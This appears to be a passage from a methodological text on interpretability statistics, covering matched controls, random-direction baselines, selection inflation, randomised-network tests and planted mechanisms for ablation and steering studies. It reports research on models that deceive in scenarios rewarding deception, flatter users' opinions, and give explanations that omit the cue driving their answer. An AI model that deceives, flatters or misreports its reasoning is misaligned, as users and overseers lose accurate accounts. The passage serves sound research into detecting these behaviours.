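Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected evidence from damage to remain informative even for networks without clear modules, and discussed two models of spelling that blur the boundaries between modules. Chater denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to reveal structure, but allows that particular deficits can count against particular models. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and even this single dissociation is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

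Plaut's simulation still supports part of the inference, because the damage revealed a real difference in how the two pathways contributed to concrete and abstract words. If a double dissociation in a language model holds up on new prompts and exceeds what random lesions produce, it is good evidence that the two tasks depend on the ablated sites to different degrees. Neither general disruption nor the greater fragility of one task can explain it. However, it does not show that either site serves only one task, or that either mechanism is compact, since each lesion may cover thousands of neurons.

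## Comparison with chance and with known answers

Ablating any twenty attention heads usually does some damage, and adding a large enough vector to a model's activations usually changes what it writes. An effect is therefore evidence of localisation only to the extent that it exceeds the effect of a comparable intervention with no special connection to the behaviour. Researchers can make this comparison by intervening at random sites or along random directions, or by using networks for which the correct answer is already known.

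### Which comparison answers which doubt

A *matched control* applies the same intervention to a different site or direction that shares some property with the proposed one, such as its layer or length. A shared property cannot explain a difference between the two effects, so each match rules out only one alternative explanation.

Comparing chosen heads with random heads from the whole network can overstate the evidence for the chosen ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating ten chosen heads in layer 9 lowers a score by 30 points, while ablating ten random heads from the whole network lowers it by 6 on average. If ablating ten random heads from layer 9 lowers it by 28, nearly all of the effect comes from disturbing that layer.

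| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, equal in number | Any intervention of this size has the effect | The chosen sites may lie in a layer where everything matters |
| Random sites of the same layer and kind | The layer or the type of component is responsible | The chosen sites may matter for all text |
| Sites of equal general importance | The chosen sites matter for everything | They may serve several related behaviours |
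| Random direction of the same length | The size of the push is responsible | The chosen direction may disrupt the model more than most |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure finds such an effect whatever the labels | The shuffled direction may keep part of the real one |
| Random direction that disrupts unrelated prompts equally | General disruption is responsible | The chosen direction may also affect related behaviours |

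### Twenty-four components out of 476

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studies whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on whatever caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question comes with a cue that points to a wrong option. In the main experiments, the cue is a sentence reporting that an expert chose that option. This cue makes three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to pick the wrong option, but their explanations rarely mention the expert.

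An earlier experiment, with a different cue, was designed to find the components that carry the cue's influence on the answer. In Qwen3 1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect on 35 questions. This was 2.85 times as much as random sets of components of the same kinds from the same layers, which implies that the random sets recovered about 32%.

The 24 components, 5% of the total, recover 91% of the effect, while random sets of the same size from the same layers recover about a third. The shares recovered by different sets therefore overlap and cannot be added up, so the 91% does not imply that the other components contribute only 9%. The gap between the 24 components and the random sets is reasonable evidence that the 24 matter more than their neighbours, but weaker evidence that the others matter little.

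The advantage also depended on the measure. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence instead of a single output position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that whole-sequence scores fail to localise even a circuit that is known to exist. That goes a little too far, because the experiment shows that the cue causes the answer but does not independently show where in the network this happens. The single-position score might instead have made the pathway look more compact than it is.

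Matching by layer and kind also does not control for general importance. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, and a search for large effects will tend to pick them. The paper argues that a comparison set should match the chosen components on general importance as well. This is harder because it requires first measuring each component's effect on unrelated text.

A further experiment isolates the variable more directly. It copies internal states from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained. The prediction at the start of the explanation moved by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. When the copied states came from a run with a cue for a different option, it moved by 0.189. Half the sum of these numbers is the generic part, which any donor would produce, and half the difference is the part that depends on the cue:

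generic = (0.194 + 0.189)/2 ≈ 0.192

cue-specific = (0.189 − 0.194)/2 ≈ −0.003

Almost all of the movement was generic, and Eftekharizadeh traced it to misaligned positions, which had put states from the cue's words onto other words. With the positions aligned, the difference between the two donors was −0.0017 (95% interval −0.041 to 0.022). It would have been true to report that patching "moved the explanation by a fifth", but this would not have been evidence about the cue.

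### Three controls for a steering vector

For a direction, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this control and two stricter ones on steering vectors built from average differences between contrasting answers. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery of the user's opinions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score was the probability the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, out of two possible answers.

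Raj chose each vector's layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested 109 distinct settings on new questions. The average gain in the intended direction was 0.124, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. For each setting, Raj drew 20 directions of each control type. The last column below shows the number of settings in which the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls. The pooled figures combine Raj's results for each model.

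| Control | Average gain | Settings in which the real vector was clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random direction, equal disruption of unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

Raj shuffled the labels by swapping the two answers in each pair with probability one half, then recomputed the average difference and rescaled it to the original length. Raj matched disruption by adjusting a random direction's strength until it changed the next-token predictions on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence. This worked for 94.7% of the attempts.

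The last column is better evidence than the averages near zero because it reflects how widely the controls spread. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects. The average gain would therefore be close to zero even if every random direction changed the behaviour a great deal.

Shuffled labels have a further peculiarity. Take four pairs whose differences all equal the same vector μ, and suppose the shuffle swaps one of them. The average is then

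(μ + μ + μ − μ)/4 = μ/2

and rescaling it to the original length gives μ again. A shuffle that swaps three pairs gives −μ. (If it swaps two, the average is zero and there is no direction to rescale.) Every usable "null" direction is then the real direction or its reverse, although the gains average about zero. Real pairs differ in many ways, so a shuffled direction usually keeps only part of μ. Even so, this may explain why the real vectors beat the shuffled ones least often, and it makes 72% a less disappointing figure than it first appears.

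Twenty draws is also a small sample. If the real vector were another draw from the same population, it would still beat all 20 controls about 4.8% of the time (1 in 21). Raj therefore treats the percentile comparison as descriptive, not as a calibrated significance test. However, the results lean the same way in all 109 settings across four models, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall pattern. The study supports the claim that these directions have effects that generic perturbations lack, but as Raj points out, it does not show that any of them is the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

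### A random direction that was not neutral

Steering along a random direction can also have an effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo 3.1 32B along the classifier's direction while it wrote stories, and measured the share of events in each story that changed these relations. Their control was one random vector of the same length, at right angles to the classifier's direction.

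The table gives the change in percentage points at the two highest strengths, each based on 100 stories per condition.

| | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events, against no steering | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Away from social events, against no steering | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random vector, against no steering | −6.58 | −7.81 |
| Towards, against the random vector | +23.70 | +33.88 |
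| Away, against the random vector | −17.78 | −24.88 |

The random vector reduced social events on its own. The p-values, 0.0072 and 0.0036, are not adjusted for the six strengths tried, but both stay below 0.05 when multiplied by six. Subtracting the published contrasts also shows the reduction growing steadily from strength 2 upwards, which chance would not usually produce.

Steering towards social events looks stronger when compared with the random vector than with no steering, while steering away looks weaker. About a quarter of the reduction from steering away could be an effect of adding any vector of this size. But Jung and colleagues tested only one random vector, which they call a limited control, and another might have given a larger share. A report of such an experiment should include both baselines and enough random directions to show how much their effects vary.

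Their pilot with Gemma 4 31B shows why matching a random vector's length to the steering vector's is not enough. At strength 16, both steering directions reduced social events by 23.67 points, but all 30 stories in each direction had degenerated into text with no events. The random vector of the same length left every story coherent, so a length-matched comparison would make this damage look like evidence that the classifier's direction controls social events. Comparing with a random vector strong enough to damage unrelated text equally would have revealed the problem.

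### How a weaker control passes a false result

In Eftekharizadeh's test of a direction, the choice of control decides the outcome. In Llama 3.2 3B, a linear fit to the state at layer 2 recovered which option the cue had named, explaining about 95% of the variation on held-out questions. The experiment erased the fitted direction from the state at the end of the original question and measured how far the prediction at the start of the explanation moved towards what a different cue would have produced.

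| Direction erased | Movement, as a share of changing the cue |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the cue | 0.28% |
| Random, matched to how activations vary | −0.10%, −0.03% and −0.07% in three repeats |
| Fitted to shuffled cue labels | 0.18%, 0.22% and 0.17% in three repeats |

The fitted direction did reliably better than the random one in every repeat, but the same fitting procedure with scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, well above the protocol's preset limit of 50%. A researcher who had made only the random comparison could have reported that the explanation uses the cue's identity at layer 2.

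The protocol also set an upper bound on the ratio between the two effects, and by that rule the random direction passed in only one of the three repeats, so the weaker control was not quite as permissive as the headline result implies. The shuffled directions are still combinations of differences between states with different cues, so they may keep some of what the cue changes, as in the example with μ. The result is therefore good evidence against the claim that the effect depends on *which* option the cue named, but weaker evidence that the explanation ignores the cue altogether. Eftekharizadeh claims only that use of the cue is "not established".

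Erasing directions of equal length can remove different amounts of the state, because erasing a direction removes only the part of the state that lies along it. If the state is (1, 8), erasing (1, 0) removes 1 and erasing (0, 1) removes 8. In the comparison above, erasing the random direction removed about 1.9 times as much of the state as erasing the fitted one. Erasing the shuffled direction removed about the same amount as erasing the fitted one, so it is the fairer comparison.

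In another model, Llama 3.2 1B, the same imbalance favoured the hypothesis. Replacing the state's value along the cue direction passed every preset test, and the shuffled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of the effect. However, the edits along the shuffled directions were only 36% to 39% as large as those along the cue direction. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, equal edits would have raised the shuffled directions' share to between 42% and 65%, a range that spans the limit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and the imbalance without rescaling the results, which is sensible because a correction devised after seeing them would also need to be justified.

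### The best of a thousand

All of these comparisons assume that researchers chose the site before measuring its effect. Usually, though, they search many sites and choose the one with the largest measured effect, which tends to be inflated by chance. If 1,000 heads have no real effect and their measured effects are independent, normally distributed noise, the largest will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. A test that treated this head as the only one measured would give a p-value of about 0.0006.

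The inflation is worse for a set of components. Suppose none of 476 components has any effect, and each measurement is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 24 largest values average about 2.1, so they add up to about 49. A random set of 24 sums to about 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √24, or 4.9. The selected set is therefore about ten standard deviations above the random sets on the data used to select it, even though no component has an effect. Comparing a selected set with random ones is a fair test only on data that was not used for the selection.

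One way to account for luck in the search is to repeat the entire search on data or networks in which the effect cannot exist, and compare the largest effect from the real search with the largest effects from those searches. The other is to keep the selected component fixed and measure its effect again on new prompts, where luck in the original search does not carry over. Matched controls are still needed with held-out prompts, because a head that matters for all text will have a large effect on those prompts too.

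Two of Eftekharizadeh's results were weaker on a second set of questions. On the explanation, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much as random ones in one subset of questions, but only 1.85 times as much in an independent subset, below the preset requirement of 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the questions used to settle the design, and the interval excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.06% and the interval included zero.

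Selection does not always inflate the measured gain much. In Raj's study, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones, because the real effects were large compared with the noise. Raj also required that steering lower scores on three general tests by no more than a set limit, and this condition was met less reliably on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings met both conditions on new questions, and with a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Searching for the strongest setting that just satisfies a limit favours settings whose measured damage was low by chance. Raj also suggests that the required confidence bounds are hard to meet with a one-point limit even if the true damage is small.

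In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) held out whole environments instead of individual prompts. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, such as selling a car with hidden defects. To find where a model commits to deception, they kept its reasoning up to a given sentence, generated 50 continuations and measured the share that ended in deception. They counted a rise of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next as a commitment.

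The search picks the largest jump, so it will find some that are due to chance. In the worst case, the difference between two rates based on 50 continuations each has a standard error of 0.1, and chance alone would produce a difference above 0.3 about once in 700 comparisons. With 14 or 15 points tested per trace, about 2% of traces would show a false commitment. The observed share of deceptive traces with a commitment ranged from 16% to 58%, so picking the largest jump can explain only a small part of it.

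They then used a fast gradient-based method to estimate the effect of patching each head. Patching fewer than 10% of the heads, chosen in one environment, suppressed deceptive commitment in the others too. Testing in other environments guards against choosing heads that looked important by luck or because of the wording of one game. It does not rule out that patching so many heads disrupts long reasoning in general, since 10% of the heads in a 1,024-head model is about 100. Patching random sets of the same size tests whether any 100 heads would have the same effect, and patching sets drawn from the same layers tests whether the effect comes from the layers rather than the particular heads. To support a claim about deception in particular, patching the chosen heads should also disrupt honest reasoning less than patching those sets does.

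### Circuits from a different sample of prompts

A location can also depend on which prompts the researcher used. Eftekharizadeh first computed a cue direction by averaging the differences over 20 questions, and chose layer 12 of Qwen3 1.7B. That location was the result of a single unusual question, which supplied 84% of the average. On questions left out of the fit, the direction pointed slightly the wrong way. A later method, which allowed for up to seven answer options instead of a single axis, led to layer 3 instead. Layer 12 scored 0.004 on that method's criterion, where 1 is a perfect fit.

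The check is easy to run. The researcher draws many samples of prompts, repeats the search on each, and records how often each component is selected. Two random sets of 24 components out of 476 share 24²/476, or about 1.2, on average. If the 24-component circuits from two samples share 12, the overlap is ten times what chance would give, so the search is not selecting components at random. But half of the components selected from one sample would be missing from the other, so a claim about any particular component needs to be supported by that component's selection frequency.

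Stable selection does not prove a mechanism. A head that matters for all text will be selected in every sample, and so will a component that looks essential because the replacement value is biased. An unstable circuit may result from noisy measurements, or from redundancy in the behaviour that leads the search to select different components each time. Joint ablation can help distinguish noise from redundancy.

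### Randomised networks

A method that finds a convincing mechanism in a network with random weights will probably find one anywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this observation into a test. Its title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis, run without correction for the number of places tested, found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. The researcher runs the whole analysis, including any search, on the trained network and on B randomised ones, and computes

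p = (1 + exceedances)/(B + 1)

where an exceedance is a randomised network that scores at least as high as the trained one.

Suppose the best of 1,000 heads in the trained network scores 3.5 standard deviations above the average head, and the best head in 41 of 199 randomised networks scores at least as high. Then p = (1 + 41)/(199 + 1) = 0.21, which is not evidence of localisation. Treating the best head as the only candidate would have given p of about 0.0002.

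The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the possible outcomes, so p can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. The same limit applies to other tests based on resampling. In one of their secondary analyses, Jung and colleagues ran 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but the correction for 1,300 tests required one below 0.00004. No comparison could have reached significance, so they rightly do not treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect. They would have needed at least 25,999 resamples per comparison.

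Some earlier results would fail such a test. Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps that could align an algorithm with randomly initialised language models, and Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger illusory direction after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

Passing the test is less informative than failing it. A randomised network usually cannot perform the task, so a trained network may beat it simply because it has learned something, regardless of where in the network it is stored. The test checks whether the method would find structure in noise. A claim that one head matters more than the one beside it requires a comparison with other heads in the *same* trained network.

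### Networks with a planted answer

A comparison with chance shows what a method finds when there is nothing to find. To test whether the method finds the right place when there is one, researchers have to build a network in which they already know where that place is.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted memories by training only a small set of weights in a language model to reproduce a new piece of text. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those weights. All five showed some ability to do so, and those adapted from network pruning (which removes parts a network can do without) did well. However, even the successful methods selected neurons that were not specific to a single memorised text.

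A second benchmark used texts that models had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where these memories are truly located, so each method was scored by how far dropping out its selected neurons erased the text. The two benchmarks ranked the five methods consistently, which is useful evidence that methods that do better on planted memories also do better on ordinary ones. It does not show that a method's hit rate on planted weights also holds for ordinary memories.

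Compiled transformers offer a stricter test because their weights come from a program instead of training, so their designer knows every step. Even in these models, the correct circuit depends on the kind of ablation used. As described earlier, three search algorithms seemed to miss part of a compiled circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit matched their kind of ablation. A poor score on a known circuit can therefore result from using the wrong reference circuit.

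A third approach trains an ordinary-looking model but decides beforehand which weights may learn a given piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* does this to test methods that remove knowledge. The approach shows where training stored the information, but not which components *use* it, since the rest of the network still has to recognise the relevant prompt and turn the stored information into an answer. A method that highlights some of those other components may therefore have correctly identified part of the computation, even though the information is not stored there.

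How far such results transfer depends on how closely the planted case resembles the natural one. The planted sites are compact by design, but what a model learns in ordinary training may be spread out, redundant or shared with other behaviours. Eftekharizadeh makes the same point about the expert's opinion in the prompt. The opinion is a strong, known cause tied to particular words, whereas a bias from training may be weaker and not tied to any particular words.

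When a method is tested on a planted mechanism, a failure is usually more informative than a success. If the method cannot find a compact site that somebody planted, there is little reason to trust it on ordinary knowledge, unless the planting was so artificial that nothing learned would resemble it. Similarly, in Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial activations, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well but missed most of the true features. A success shows that the method works when the mechanism is compact, but not how it behaves when the mechanism is distributed. A fair benchmark would therefore plant some distributed mechanisms too, to check that the method does not report a compact site for them.

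### Stating what the comparison assumes

A control supports a conclusion only if the two interventions being compared differ in no relevant way except the property the claim is about. This condition is easy to break without noticing. In Eftekharizadeh's main experiments, the answer being explained always stays the same, so when the cue changes from option C to option D, the expert both names a different option and now disagrees with the answer. Either difference could cause an effect, so Eftekharizadeh does not claim that any reported effect is specific to the option named.

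It also lists the layers, controls, thresholds and number of repeats that the author fixed before opening the test data. The author chose the layer from which a linear fit could best recover the cue, rather than the one where an intervention worked best. This rule protects the test from selection, but the paper acknowledges that it favours early layers close to the cue's own words, while the cue may influence the explanation elsewhere. Without that caveat, a reader might take the negative result at layer 2 or 3 to apply to the whole network.

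Without such disclosure, readers supply the missing assumptions themselves, usually generous ones. Joshi and colleagues' audit of published claims suggests that this problem is common. A better-specified claim can be short. For example, it could state that, on 35 questions and at one position in the output, the 24 components recovered 2.85 times as much of the cue's effect as random components of the same layers and kinds, which were not matched for general importance.
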